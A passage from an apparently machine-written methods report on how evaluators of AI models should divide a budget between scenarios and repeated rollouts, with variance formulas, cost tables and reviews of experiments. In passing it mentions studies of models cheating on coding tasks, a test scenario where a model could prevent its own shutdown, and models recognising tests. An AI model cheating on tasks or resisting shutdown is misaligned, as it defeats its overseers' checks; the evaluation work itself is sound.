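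Qwen 3 has the lowest bound although its labels changed less often than Llama's. It refused 92.5% of the time, so refusal rates could vary less between requests. At temperature zero, the four models' bounds rise to between 0.59 and 0.93. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0–4.3% of refusal verdicts flipped between runs because of server batching, even though the models always chose the most probable token.

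Larsen found that the unstable requests were concentrated in one category. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% had less than 80% agreement across the 20 runs at all temperatures, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Adding or dropping such a category changes ρ for the whole test.

He concludes that a single run per request is unreliable and recommends three or more at higher temperatures. That advice suits an evaluator who wants the right verdict on each request, but extra runs improve the estimate of the average refusal rate only slightly. With 876 requests run once each, Llama's refusal rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and no number of additional runs of the same requests could bring it below 1.1.

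The reruns of the sycophancy benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues allow a direct calculation of ρ for a propensity. They give a σ_w² of about 0.145. The three chatbots' failure rates on the full benchmark give an average total variance of 0.24, so ρ is about 1 − 0.145/0.24, or 0.40. The share of scenarios with three identical verdicts implies that ρ for the individual chatbots is between 0.26 and 0.49.

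The table gives the optimal rollout count m* at three cost ratios R. Where it shows ranges, the highest ρ corresponds to the lowest m*. An m* below 1 means one rollout.

| Test | Scenarios × rollouts | ρ | m*, R = 1 | m*, R = 10 | m*, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, by level | 26 to 86 × 64 | 0.30–0.77 | 0.5–1.5 | 1.7–4.8 | 5–15 |
| FRAMES | 50 × 64 | 0.50–0.74 | 0.6–1.0 | 1.9–3.2 | 6–10 |
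| GSM8K (agreement) | 300 × 20 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 11 |
| AIME (agreement) | 150 × 20 | 0.48 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Professional tasks | 87 × 5 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| MT-Bench (computed) | 80 × 10 | 0.32–0.50 | 1.0–1.5 | 3.2–4.6 | 10–15 |
| MindEval (computed) | 50 × 5 | 0.07–0.14 | 2.5–3.6 | 8–11 | 25–36 |
| Refusals, temperature 1 (computed) | 876 × 5 | at least 0.34–0.82 | at most 0.5–1.4 | at most 1.5–4.4 | at most 5–14 |
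| Sycophancy (computed) | 100 × 3 | about 0.40 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 12 |

In every test except MindEval, one or two rollouts per scenario are enough when a scenario costs no more than a rollout, and 5 to 15 are optimal when it costs 100 times as much. The refusal and sycophancy values fall within the range of the capability tests, but they cover only two behaviours, both common in their test sets. For a behaviour that appears in only a handful of scenarios, ρ depends almost entirely on how often those scenarios trigger it.

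### How uncertain an estimate of ρ is

If scores followed a normal distribution, the standard error of an estimated ρ would be approximately

(1−ρ)(1 + (m−1)ρ) × √(2 / (m(m−1)(n−1)))

Yes/no scores can be far from normally distributed. For AIME, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.54, close to the 0.41 to 0.54 that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe report. For GSM8K it gives 0.39 to 0.48, while they report 0.21 to 0.62, even though GSM8K had twice as many problems. The model gave the same answer every time on 283 of the 300 GSM8K problems, so the estimate depends on the other 17. Their intervals come from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole problems at random with replacement and recomputes ρ each time. Evaluations of rare behaviours are likely to produce data like GSM8K's, so the bootstrap is a better choice for them too.

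The next table gives what a pilot with five rollouts per scenario would show in the running example (ρ = 0.3), if the true rates follow the beta distribution used earlier. The figures come from a large-sample approximation for yes/no scores, so the row for five scenarios is only a rough guide.

| Scenarios in the pilot | Standard error of ρ | Range for 95% of estimates | m* at R = 100 over that range |
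|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0 to 0.83 | 5 to no limit |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.56 | 9 to 49 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 11 to 26 |

Five scenarios give almost no information about ρ, and any ratio of variances has this problem when there are few groups. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated how reliably a combined score would distinguish the models. Even with more than 60,000 scored responses, his reliability coefficient was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

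Conditions can also change between sets of runs. Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 of their 87 tasks another five times with the same model and settings. In the original runs, 25% of the 87 tasks had moved between score bands, so a random selection of 50 would be expected to include about 13 such tasks. In the new runs, 23 of the 50 (46%) moved, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the service behind the model changes from week to week, a pilot run in a single afternoon will miss part of the variation.

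### Error bars when scenarios are few

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that such intervals work for benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually much too narrow for small ones. They advise against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

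For the population target, each scenario counts as one data point. The running example has 645 rollouts but only 43 scenarios, well below that limit.

The interval can fail badly for the earlier population, in which eight scenarios out of ten never trigger the behaviour. An evaluator who draws five scenarios from a large population of this kind has a 33% chance of drawing only scenarios that never trigger it. Every score is then zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although the true rate is 10%. The bootstrap also fails, because every resample contains only zeros. With 20 scenarios, the chance of such a draw falls to about 1%.

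In less extreme cases, replacing 1.96 with a value from the t distribution widens the interval. The multiplier becomes 2.78 for five scenarios and 2.02 for 43. The wider interval accounts for uncertainty in the standard error but not for a lopsided distribution of scenario averages. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods and provide a software library for the Bayesian ones. A Bayesian interval starts from a range of plausible rates, so it keeps some width even when every score is zero.

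### Planning with a range

A pilot needs at least two rollouts per scenario, but more can give a more precise estimate of ρ. For a fixed total of 100 rollouts in the running example, the standard error of ρ would be 0.16 with 50 scenarios of two rollouts each, 0.13 with 20 scenarios of five, and 0.15 with ten scenarios of ten. When scenarios are expensive, the evaluator can improve precision by adding rollouts to existing ones. Going from five to 15 rollouts on each of 20 scenarios costs $400 and lowers the standard error from 0.13 to 0.10.

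If the pilot's scenarios come from the same population as the rest, she can use them as the first 20 of the main evaluation and choose m for the remainder once she has estimated ρ. Before that, results from similar tests can give her a starting range for ρ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) proposes using earlier results to plan the precision of language-model evaluations.

After a pilot of 20 scenarios with five rollouts each, a planner might estimate the ICC at 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.56. Wu, Wong and Crespi (2017), in *Maximin Optimal Designs for Cluster Randomized Trials*, warn against planning with a single best guess when the ICC is uncertain. They use a maximin design instead. The planner specifies a plausible range for each unknown quantity. For each possible design, she finds the values in those ranges at which it does worst compared with the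 best design for those values. She then picks the design whose worst relative performance is highest. Wu and colleagues use this method to divide clusters between the two arms of a trial, but it works equally well for choosing the number of rollouts per scenario.

The table shows how far the standard error would exceed its minimum in the running example, ignoring the rounding of n.

| Rollouts per scenario | If ρ = 0.04 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.56 |
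|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34% | 2% | 0% |
| 15 | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| 26 | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 49 | 0% | 8% | 13% |

The maximin choice is 26 rollouts per scenario, which keeps the standard error within 5% of the minimum over the whole range of ρ. The best guess of 15 would do slightly better if ρ is 0.3 but could raise the standard error by 16% if ρ is very low. As the flatness bound implies, a single m can be nearly optimal across even a wide range of ρ.

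The same uncertainty has a much larger effect on the precision she achieves. With $10,000 she can afford 39 scenarios with 26 rollouts each. At an overall rate of 20%, the standard error will then be 1.8 points if ρ is 0.04, 3.7 if it is 0.3 and 4.9 if it is 0.56. To reach a standard error of 2 points, she would need 31, 131 or 231 scenarios, at a cost of about $8,000, $33,000 or $58,000. If she needs to guarantee a given precision, she should therefore choose the number of scenarios based on the highest ρ in her range.

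## Cost records: what a scenario and a rollout cost

The running example's prices of $200 per scenario and $2 per rollout were invented, but published figures for agent tasks are close to them. For chat scenarios and scenarios written by a language model, the cost ratio R ranges from below 1 to several hundred.

### What belongs to each price

The cost of a scenario, c_s, covers everything the evaluator pays for each time she adds one. She has to write the situation, build its environment of files and tools, check that it looks realistic, have someone review it, and write its scoring rule. The cost of a rollout, c_r, covers the tokens the tested model reads and writes, the tokens of any model that plays the user, machine time, the call to the judge, and any human time spent reading the transcript.

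Some expenses don't grow with n or m, so they belong in neither price. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes scenarios from a description of a behaviour, plays them out against a model and scores the transcripts. The team needed "a few days" to design and generate evaluations of four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models. If that means four working days for one person at $60 an hour (an assumption, like every hourly rate below), the labour came to about $480 per behaviour. The most hands-on work was checking sample scenarios and adjusting the settings, which takes about as long for 50 scenarios as for 500. The evaluator should subtract such costs from her budget C before planning. If she divides them among the scenarios instead, she will overestimate R and run each scenario too often.

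### The price of a rollout

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per rollout, so the cost was about $16 per million tokens.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) give a similar estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They put a transcript from a demanding training task at around 100,000 tokens, which costs $1.50 at $15 per million tokens. They expected transcripts to reach half a million tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 at the same price. The first figure comes from their experience selling training tasks and the second from extrapolating a trend.

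Run costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs, each taking one agent through one benchmark, or $190 per run. The median cost of taking an agent through eight benchmarks was roughly $800, or $100 per benchmark, so a minority of expensive runs probably raises the average. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass through the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or around a dollar per attempt. One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models.

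In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, a model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually consumes the most tokens because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and the models cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Over 30 turns, Petri's default limit, the auditor and the tested model together read about 930,000 tokens to produce a transcript of 30,000, and the audit costs about $3.40. A 15-turn audit costs about $1, because the amount of reading grows with the square of the length. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has already processed, the 30-turn audit also costs about $1.

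Stopping rollouts early also saves money. *EarlyEval* predicts an agent's result partway through a run, which lowers c_r and therefore raises m*. But stopping early can miss a propensity that appears late in a conversation, and a model may wrongly conclude that the behaviour has appeared. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments with conversations of up to 25 turns, the model playing the user ended 45% of them early by declaring too soon that the behaviour had appeared.

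Human reading can cost more than everything else in a rollout. The transcripts described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) often run to tens of thousands of tokens. Reading a 30,000-token transcript takes about an hour and a half, which costs $90 at $60 an hour. If a person had to score every rollout in the running example, c_r would rise from $2 to $92, R would fall to 2.2 and the optimum would be two rollouts per scenario. Most evaluators therefore use a judge model and have people check only a sample. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and had five people score each of 50 transcripts to validate the judge. This validation is a fixed cost, so it doesn't affect m*.

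### The price of a scenario

AI laboratories buy tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt and the score is used to update the model. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

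The environment can cost extra. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A replica can host hundreds of tasks, so its price counts towards c_s only if each new scenario needs its own environment. If the evaluator buys one replica for the whole test, the price is a fixed cost.

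Training tasks are only a proxy for evaluation scenarios. A training task needs a grader that the model can't trick, and the model must succeed at least occasionally or it learns nothing. A propensity scenario needs no solution, but its temptation has to look natural. The prices also include the seller's margin, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. An evaluator might want exclusive rights because a scenario that gets into the training data may stop working as a test. Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year, but most of the prices Barber and Denain collected are lower.

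A chat scenario needs no environment. If someone spends an hour writing it and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing it, it costs $90. In a conversation with five user messages and five replies, the tested model, the simulated user and the judge might together write 6,000 tokens and read 35,000, which would cost about $0.20 at the token prices above.

A language model can write a 3,000-token scenario description for about $0.05. Petrova and Burden had people review every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour. Ten minutes of such review would cost $10.

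The table gives the cost ratios calculated from these figures and the best whole number of rollouts per scenario at ρ = 0.3. The agent task rows combine the task prices from the interviews with the average rollout cost from Kapoor and colleagues. The chat and generated rows are estimates based on the assumptions above.

| Type of scenario | c_s | c_r | R | Best m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $200 | $2 | 100 | 15 |
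| Hand-built agent task, low price | $200 | $1.84 | 109 | 16 |
| Hand-built agent task, high price | $2,000 | $1.84 | 1,087 | 50 |
| Hand-written chat | $90 | $0.20 | 450 | 32 |
| Generated 30-turn audit, ten minutes' review | $10.05 | $1 | 10 | 5 |
| Generated chat, ten minutes' review | $10.05 | $0.20 | 50 | 11 |
| Generated chat, no review | $0.05 | $0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |

Human review affects the cost of a scenario more than whether a person or a model wrote it. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs as much as 50 short conversations, so a reviewed scenario is worth running about 11 times even though the text costs almost nothing. At these prices, seven seconds of review per scenario makes a second rollout worthwhile. If the reviewer rejects half of the candidates, each accepted scenario costs about $20, so R is back to 100 and the optimum is again 15 rollouts per scenario.

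Rough estimates are enough for planning. Running each hand-written chat scenario ten times instead of 32 would raise the standard error by only 5%, though running each only once would raise it by 70%. Longer agent transcripts would change the plan more. If they raised the cost to $7.50 per rollout, the optimal number of rollouts per hand-built agent task would fall from 16–50 to 8–25.

### Sharing scenarios among models

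An evaluator who tests K models can use each scenario on all of them. If each model runs every scenario m times, a scenario with its rollouts costs c_s + K m c_r. One more rollout per model then costs K c_r, so R becomes R/K and the optimal number of rollouts per model falls by a factor of √K.

With 20 models, R in the running example drops from 100 to 5, and the optimal number of rollouts per model drops from 15 to about three. A $10,000 budget for all 20 models pays for 31 scenarios at that optimum, and each model's rate has a standard error of 5.2 points. If she kept 15 rollouts per model, she could afford only 12 scenarios, and the standard error would be 6.8 points. The optimum falls from 32 rollouts to seven for the hand-written chat scenarios in the table, and from 11 to two for the reviewed generated ones.

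These numbers apply when she wants each model's own rate. If she mainly wants the differences between models, and their true rates have a correlation of 0.8, the optimum for 20 models is about eight rollouts each.

K can include models that don't exist yet. SemiAnalysis describes website replicas as one-time purchases that laboratories reuse for future models. But Gupta and colleagues warn that hand-built evaluations can lose their validity as their text enters training data or as models become more capable. An evaluator who plans for 20 future models but gets only 5 will have run each scenario half as often as she should have. The loss is small because the optimum is flat.

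Gupta and colleagues generated new suites for each of their 16 models. Generation is cheap, but comparing models on different scenarios is less precise than comparing them on identical ones. Their tool can keep the prompts fixed for single-turn tests.

### Reusing a cached prompt

When rollouts share a stored prompt, the one-off cost of processing it belongs with c_s, as in the prefill model of Tang and colleagues.

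If a scenario opens with 50,000 tokens of code, reading them at the prices above costs $0.15 in the first rollout and $0.015 in each later one. If that $0.15 is part of the running example's $2, caching raises R from 100 to 107 and the best number of rollouts from 15 to 16. Caching matters more when the scenario costs almost nothing to make. Adding the same code to the unreviewed chat scenario would give R = 0.14 without caching and 0.86 with it, which is just enough to justify a second rollout.

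The saving requires rollouts to begin with identical text and to run close enough together in time that the provider still has that text stored. In Bloom's usual mode, the model that runs the conversation writes a new system prompt and first message for each rollout, so little of the tested model's input can be reused.

### Whether cheap generation favours breadth

If a generated scenario costs five cents and a rollout costs $2, an evaluator with $10,000 could run 4,878 unreviewed scenarios once each and get a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 for the best plan with hand-written scenarios. With ten minutes of review per generated scenario, she could afford 623 scenarios with three rollouts each, for a standard error of 1.2 points. Both figures for generated scenarios assume that the scenarios are independent draws from the population she cares about.

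If the unreviewed scenarios are less realistic, the estimate may shift, and increasing n or m won't reduce that error. A shift of more than 3.5 points would make the unreviewed suite less accurate than the 43 hand-written scenarios. It would also be hard to detect, because a comparison between the two sets has an 80% chance of revealing a shift only if the shift is about 10 points or larger.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by showing a judge model one audit transcript and one transcript of real use and asking which was the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. The judge was wrong in 4.6% of pairs with Petri's coding audits, and in 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. These materials didn't help at first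 in a scenario where the tested model could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting the instructions raised the judge's error rate to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. The situation itself looked like a test, and a human author would have the same problem. The judge was also more likely to treat genuine conversations as tests when they involved harmful requests.

More realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its coding tasks. This offers some reassurance to users of generated scenarios, but the experiment had only five scenarios with ten audits each. At ρ = 0.3, those 50 audits are equivalent to about 14 independent observations, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 10 points. When Gupta and colleagues discarded rollouts that their judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the model as a test,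 the measured rate of self-preference rose slightly.

Human reviewers can remove the least convincing scenarios. Petrova and Burden asked people with AI experience to rate 100 of their scenarios after review, and the average rating was 4.10 out of 5. That average includes ratings for clarity and relevance, which even a contrived scenario can have. The averages for plausibility and naturalness were lower, at 3.86 and 3.91. Petrova and Burden didn't collect ratings for rejected scenarios, so the results don't show how much review improved the set.

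Greater realism can raise both the scenario cost, c_s, and the rollout cost, c_r. Finding a suitable codebase for each scenario adds to c_s. The classifier that Anthropic added to Petri in January 2026 checks the auditor's behaviour at every turn, which adds to c_r. R rises or falls depending on which cost grows by the larger factor.

Generated scenarios may also resemble one another. Anthropic found that models were not particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch but were effective at turning one seed into a set of variants. Such a set is a scenario family, as described earlier, so each variant adds less than an unrelated scenario would. Erdil and colleagues also argue that procedural generation covers a narrower range of tasks than hand-crafting, but they offer no measurements and sell hand-crafted tasks.

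With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios and variations on them. With the family variances used earlier, such a suite would have a standard error of 7.8 points, compared with 5.7 for 50 unrelated scenarios run once each. Gupta and colleagues compared groups of five variants with five repeats of the same scenario. In both cases, scores varied most when the group's average was in the middle of the scale. Scores from 1 to 10 would show this pattern anyway, because a group that averages close to 1 or 10 has little room to vary, so the pattern isn't evidence that a variant is worth no more than a repeat. To find out what a variant adds, one would have to compare the variance between variants with the variance between repeats.

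The choice of generator also affects which scenarios the evaluator gets. Gupta and colleagues had four models write 100 questions each to test for political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. GPT-5's questions were almost all politically neutral, and Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than the others. No version of the experiment produced many questions about culture. Generating more questions with the same model would reproduce the same mix.

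Cheap generation is therefore a reason to add scenarios rather than rollouts only as long as the evaluator can find new seeds. With the family variances given earlier, ten seeds leave a standard error of at least 6.0 points, however many variants she generates. She would need 28 seeds to match the 3.6-point standard error of the 43 hand-written scenarios, even with unlimited variants and rollouts for each seed.

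## Experiments: the same budget split in different ways

The variance formula predicts the error of every split of a budget. To test it, a researcher can fix the budget, run several splits and measure the error of each. Researchers who have done this with language models mostly took questions from existing datasets, so they spent the budget only on rollouts. In that case, the proof for rollout-only budgets applies, and one rollout per question should give the most accurate estimate of an average.

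### Questions, trajectories and reads

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) contains the most direct comparison. Ning and colleagues tested a system that searches the web before answering a question. A language model writes four search queries, a program selects five documents from the results, and the model answers from those documents. To find out whether answers improve when the model sees earlier results before writing its next query, they scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one and estimated the difference in score between searching with and without that feedback.

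An evaluator can repeat such a test at three levels: with a new question, with a new set of searches for the same question (a *trajectory*), or with a new answer from the documents the model has already found (a *read*). A question corresponds to a scenario and a trajectory to a rollout. An extra read repeats only the last step of a rollout.

The three designs used nearly the same number of tokens. The standard errors come from the spread of results across questions, so they include variation from both the choice of questions and chance in the runs.

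| Design | Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Tokens (millions) | Standard error (points) | Forecast from all levels | Forecast from questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 446 | 2 | 1 | 34.20 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| More trajectories | 298 | 3 | 1 | 34.39 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| More reads | 174 | 2 | 5 | 34.14 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 13% below that of the three-trajectory design and 33% below that of the five-read design. Five reads used 2.6 times as many tokens per question as one but lowered the variance per question by only about 13%. Three trajectories used 1.5 times as many tokens as two and lowered the variance by about 12%. Even with the best design, the 95% interval for the effect of feedback ran from −0.3 to +3.7 points, so the study did not establish that feedback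 helps.

Ning and colleagues based their forecasts on an earlier audit of 96 other questions, with two trajectories per question and five reads per trajectory. They estimated the variance at each level and put the values into the formula for nested levels, which gave forecasts within 4% of all three measured errors. A much cruder method, dividing a fixed variance per question by the number of questions regardless of the number of trajectories and reads, came within 3.5%. The experiment therefore confirms that the error falls with the square root of the number of questions, but it hardly tests the part of the formula that describes repeated runs. Ning and colleagues also computed the forecasts after the new runs, although they had fixed the audit's estimates beforehand.

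They examined repeated runs more closely on 48 questions with five trajectories each. With one read per trajectory, the standard error was 4.21 points for one trajectory per question and 2.83 for five. By the formula, running the same 240 trajectories on 240 questions, one per question, would have given about 1.9. One trajectory per question is the best plan under the formula when questions are free, but all three designs in the table ran at least two.

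The variance estimates depended heavily on the number of trajectories per question. With two trajectories for each of the 48 questions, an estimated 69.5% of the variance of a single result was between questions and 16.5% between trajectories. With five, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. Based on the two-trajectory estimate, going from one trajectory to five should lower the standard error by 13%, but the measured fall was 33%. Forty-eight questions were too few for two trajectories each to be enough, though two can be enough when there are many questions. Ning and colleagues recommend using more than two trajectories in any audit meant to forecast the effect of adding trajectories.

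This problem affects the choice of plan less than it affects the forecast. If questions cost money, the optimal trajectory counts under the two sets of shares would differ by a factor of about 2.2. By the flatness bound, using one count in place of the other raises the standard error by at most 8%.

### Tokens and dollars

The advantage of more questions over more reads disappears when the budget is measured in dollars. Ning and colleagues multiplied each design's variance by its cost to compare what the designs would cost at the same precision. With free searches, the five-read design cost 1.01 times as much as the design with the most questions (interval 0.62 to 1.40). If search fees were nearly the whole cost, the ratio would be 0.88 (interval 0.55 to 1.23). Both intervals include 1, so neither result shows which design is cheaper.

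The two designs used the same number of tokens, but the published ratios imply that the five-read design's model fees were about 45% of the other's. Repeated reads send the same documents to the model, so most of their input is billed at the cached price. The five-read design also needed 2,128 search requests instead of 5,435. An evaluator who counts tokens will therefore underestimate how many reads she can afford.

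Adding questions gave more precision per dollar than adding trajectories. For the same precision, the three-trajectory design cost 1.31 times as much as the design with more questions when searches were free, and 1.25 times as much at $1 per 1,000 searches. The intervals for both ratios were entirely above 1. These ratios are calculated from the recorded fees, because Ning and colleagues did not run designs with equal dollar budgets.

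The best number of reads may also depend on the model. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model in the three designs, one read needed 26% fewer tokens than two for the same precision. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with one of the two methods of selecting documents, one read needed 13% more, but the interval ran from 9% fewer to 64% more. Lowering the temperature to zero cut disagreement between answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but left the standard error almost unchanged (2.36 points before, 2.38 after), so it did not replace either kind of repetition.

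### Repeated calls, new questions and new wordings

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared three strategies that used the same number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The first asked each question three times, and the second asked as many different questions as possible once each. The third, a guided strategy, piloted 30 questions, then used a decision study, the planning step from generalizability theory, to choose between new questions, new prompt wordings and repeated calls. Messing simulated 1,000 evaluations for each combination of model and temperature and measured how far the estimates were from the model's true accuracy according to the answer key.

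Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the guided strategy used new questions first and added new wordings only after using the 170 questions left over from the pilot. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided strategy, which is roughly what the formula predicts. With a third as many questions, the error should be about √3, or 1.7, times as large in an unlimited pool, and larger still in a small pool that the guided strategy nearly exhausts.

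The guided strategy's advantage over asking every question once appeared only at larger budgets. The single-call strategy's error stopped falling once it had used all the questions, while the guided strategy kept averaging over wordings until its error was about half as large. This halving applies to a fixed-set target. All wording effects together made up only 2.7% of the variance in Messing's decomposition, so averaging over them could not halve an error that also included variation from the choice of questions. An evaluator who wants the population target would do better to find more questions.

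Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, also studied a fixed set. For each of 16 model configurations, they took five recorded pass/fail results on each of 880 programming tasks and estimated the average of all 4,400 results from 1,100 of them. One design took one result from every task and a second result from 220 randomly chosen tasks. The other drew 1,100 results at random from the whole collection, which would miss about 210 tasks.

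Covering every task reduced the mean squared error by 87% in the median configuration. Under the variance formula, this implies that only about 9% of the variance in the recorded results was within tasks. The reduction is large because the target is defined over a fixed set of tasks, so including all of them eliminates the between-task error.

The 220 repeats mainly justify a narrower error bar. If each task gave the same result on every run, one run per task would yield the exact average, but an evaluator with only single runs couldn't know that repeats would have agreed. Cheng and colleagues prove that her interval has to stay fairly wide if it must be valid for every possible set of results. A few repeats let her use the observed rate of disagreement to narrow it. In the median configuration, the resulting intervals were 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling with the same number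 of results.

When Cheng and colleagues skipped some tasks so they could repeat others, the median interval was 29–35% wider than with random sampling at the four budgets they tried. On agent benchmarks where each run could include two attempts, their method produced narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. An evaluator with a population target doesn't need repeats to narrow the interval.

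The same pattern appears when the repeats are variants of a question. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has 100 templates for mathematics problems, with 20 versions of each. Going from five versions to ten reduces the standard error by 6%, and going from ten to 20 reduces it by another 3%. Unlimited versions could reduce it by at most 3.4% more. These figures fit the formula closely if two versions of a template have a correlation of about 0.41. A budget of 500 problems would then give a standard error of 2.5 points with 100 templates and five versions of each, but 4.6 points with 25 templates and 20 versions of each.

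Ranking models takes far fewer templates than measuring their accuracy, because every model answers the same problems. The ranking from ten templates had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking. Even with all 100 templates, the standard error for one model in one language was still 2.29 points.

### Many topics or many judgments

Search-engine researchers have studied a similar choice since at least 2005. They test search engines on a collection of documents and a list of *topics*, each describing what a user wants to find. Human assessors judge which documents are relevant to each topic. More judgments on one topic make the engines' scores on that topic more accurate, while more topics cover a wider range of searches.

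*Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease, 2017) reviews this work. Sanderson and Zobel (2005) and Bodoff and Li (2007), among others, found that for the same effort, many topics with few judgments each usually gave more stable results than a few topics with many judgments each. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2008) proposed adding topics until a comparison reached the desired statistical power. According to Ning and colleagues, Bodoff and Li also used generalizability theory to derive allocation rules that take costs into account.

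Making too few judgments per topic can be inefficient. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Carterette and others in which 250 topics with 20 judgments each (5,000 in total) were as reliable as 600 topics with 10 each (6,000 in total).

Kutlu and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons left out most of the time it takes to write topics. Carterette and others allowed five minutes per topic, but NIST, the US standards institute that organises the best-known search evaluations, has traditionally spent four hours. If a judgment takes 15 seconds, writing a topic takes as long as 20 judgments at five minutes per topic and 960 at four hours.

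Kutlu and colleagues gave each test a budget of 40 hours and varied the time needed to write a topic from 76 seconds to about 40 minutes. They used existing collections to check how well each reduced test reproduced the full ranking of search engines. The writing time made little difference up to 152 seconds per topic. At 304 seconds, using 80 to 110 topics worked better than using all 149 in one of the collections. At 608 seconds, 50 topics gave a rank correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.868 for all 149. The assessors had time for about 150 judgments per topic with 50 topics, but only 24 with 149.

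The optimum therefore moved towards depth as topics became more expensive, as the square-root rule predicts. But the experiment isn't an exact test of the rule, because Kutlu and colleagues used an algorithm to choose informative topics, which makes a small set more useful than a random one. Also, unlike rollouts, judgments of different documents are not independent repeats of one measurement.

Assessors also become faster as they get to know a topic. The median time per judgment fell from 15 seconds with eight judgments per topic to nine seconds with 128. This lowers the cost of collecting more judgments per topic, much as a cached prompt lowers the cost of additional rollouts. In another simulation, Kutlu and colleagues assumed that hastily written topics lead to inconsistent judgments. Under that assumption, spending part of the budget on better topics worked better than collecting more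 judgments on poor ones. An evaluator faces a similar choice between reviewing her scenarios and running them more often.

### When each scenario needs its own answer

Adding scenarios doesn't make the result for any one scenario more reliable. In the study of hard mathematics problems discussed earlier, Chakma and colleagues needed to label each problem as hard or not. Researchers use such labels to choose training problems, so a wrong label matters even if the average over all problems is accurate.

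They compared two ways of using 128 rollouts per problem. One pooled all 128 and applied the 10% threshold once. The other divided them into four blocks of 32 and called a problem hard only if it fell below the threshold in every block. Agreement between two independent evaluations, measured as before, was 0.88 with pooling and 0.79 with blocks.

For example, a problem with a true solution rate of 5% has about a 93% chance of falling below the threshold in one block of 32 rollouts, but only a 74% chance of doing so in all four blocks. With all 128 rollouts pooled, the chance is about 99%. The block rule uses the same rollouts but loses information by reducing each block to a yes/no result before combining them.

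Too few rollouts can also make an unchanged model seem to have changed. With 32 rollouts per problem, lists from two separately trained models had an agreement of 0.75. Lists from two evaluations of the same model had an agreement of only 0.80, so random variation between rollouts could account for about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between models. A published list of scenarios that a model fails would probably be similarly unstable if each scenario was run only a few times. Chakma and colleagues project that, even with pooling, an agreement of 0.95 would take 2,111 rollouts per problem.

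Extra repeats can also be useful for estimating how much results vary. Feng and colleagues derive the best split for their measure of a judge model's sensitivity to wording. For an item with r repeats under each wording, the error variance of their estimate is A/r + B/r². Let S² be the variance between items in the true effect. If the total number of calls is fixed, the A term contributes the same amount under every split, and the rest is proportional to

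rS² + B/r

The minimum is at r = √(B/S²), which can be well above one even when new items are free. They derived this result but did not test it by running different splits.

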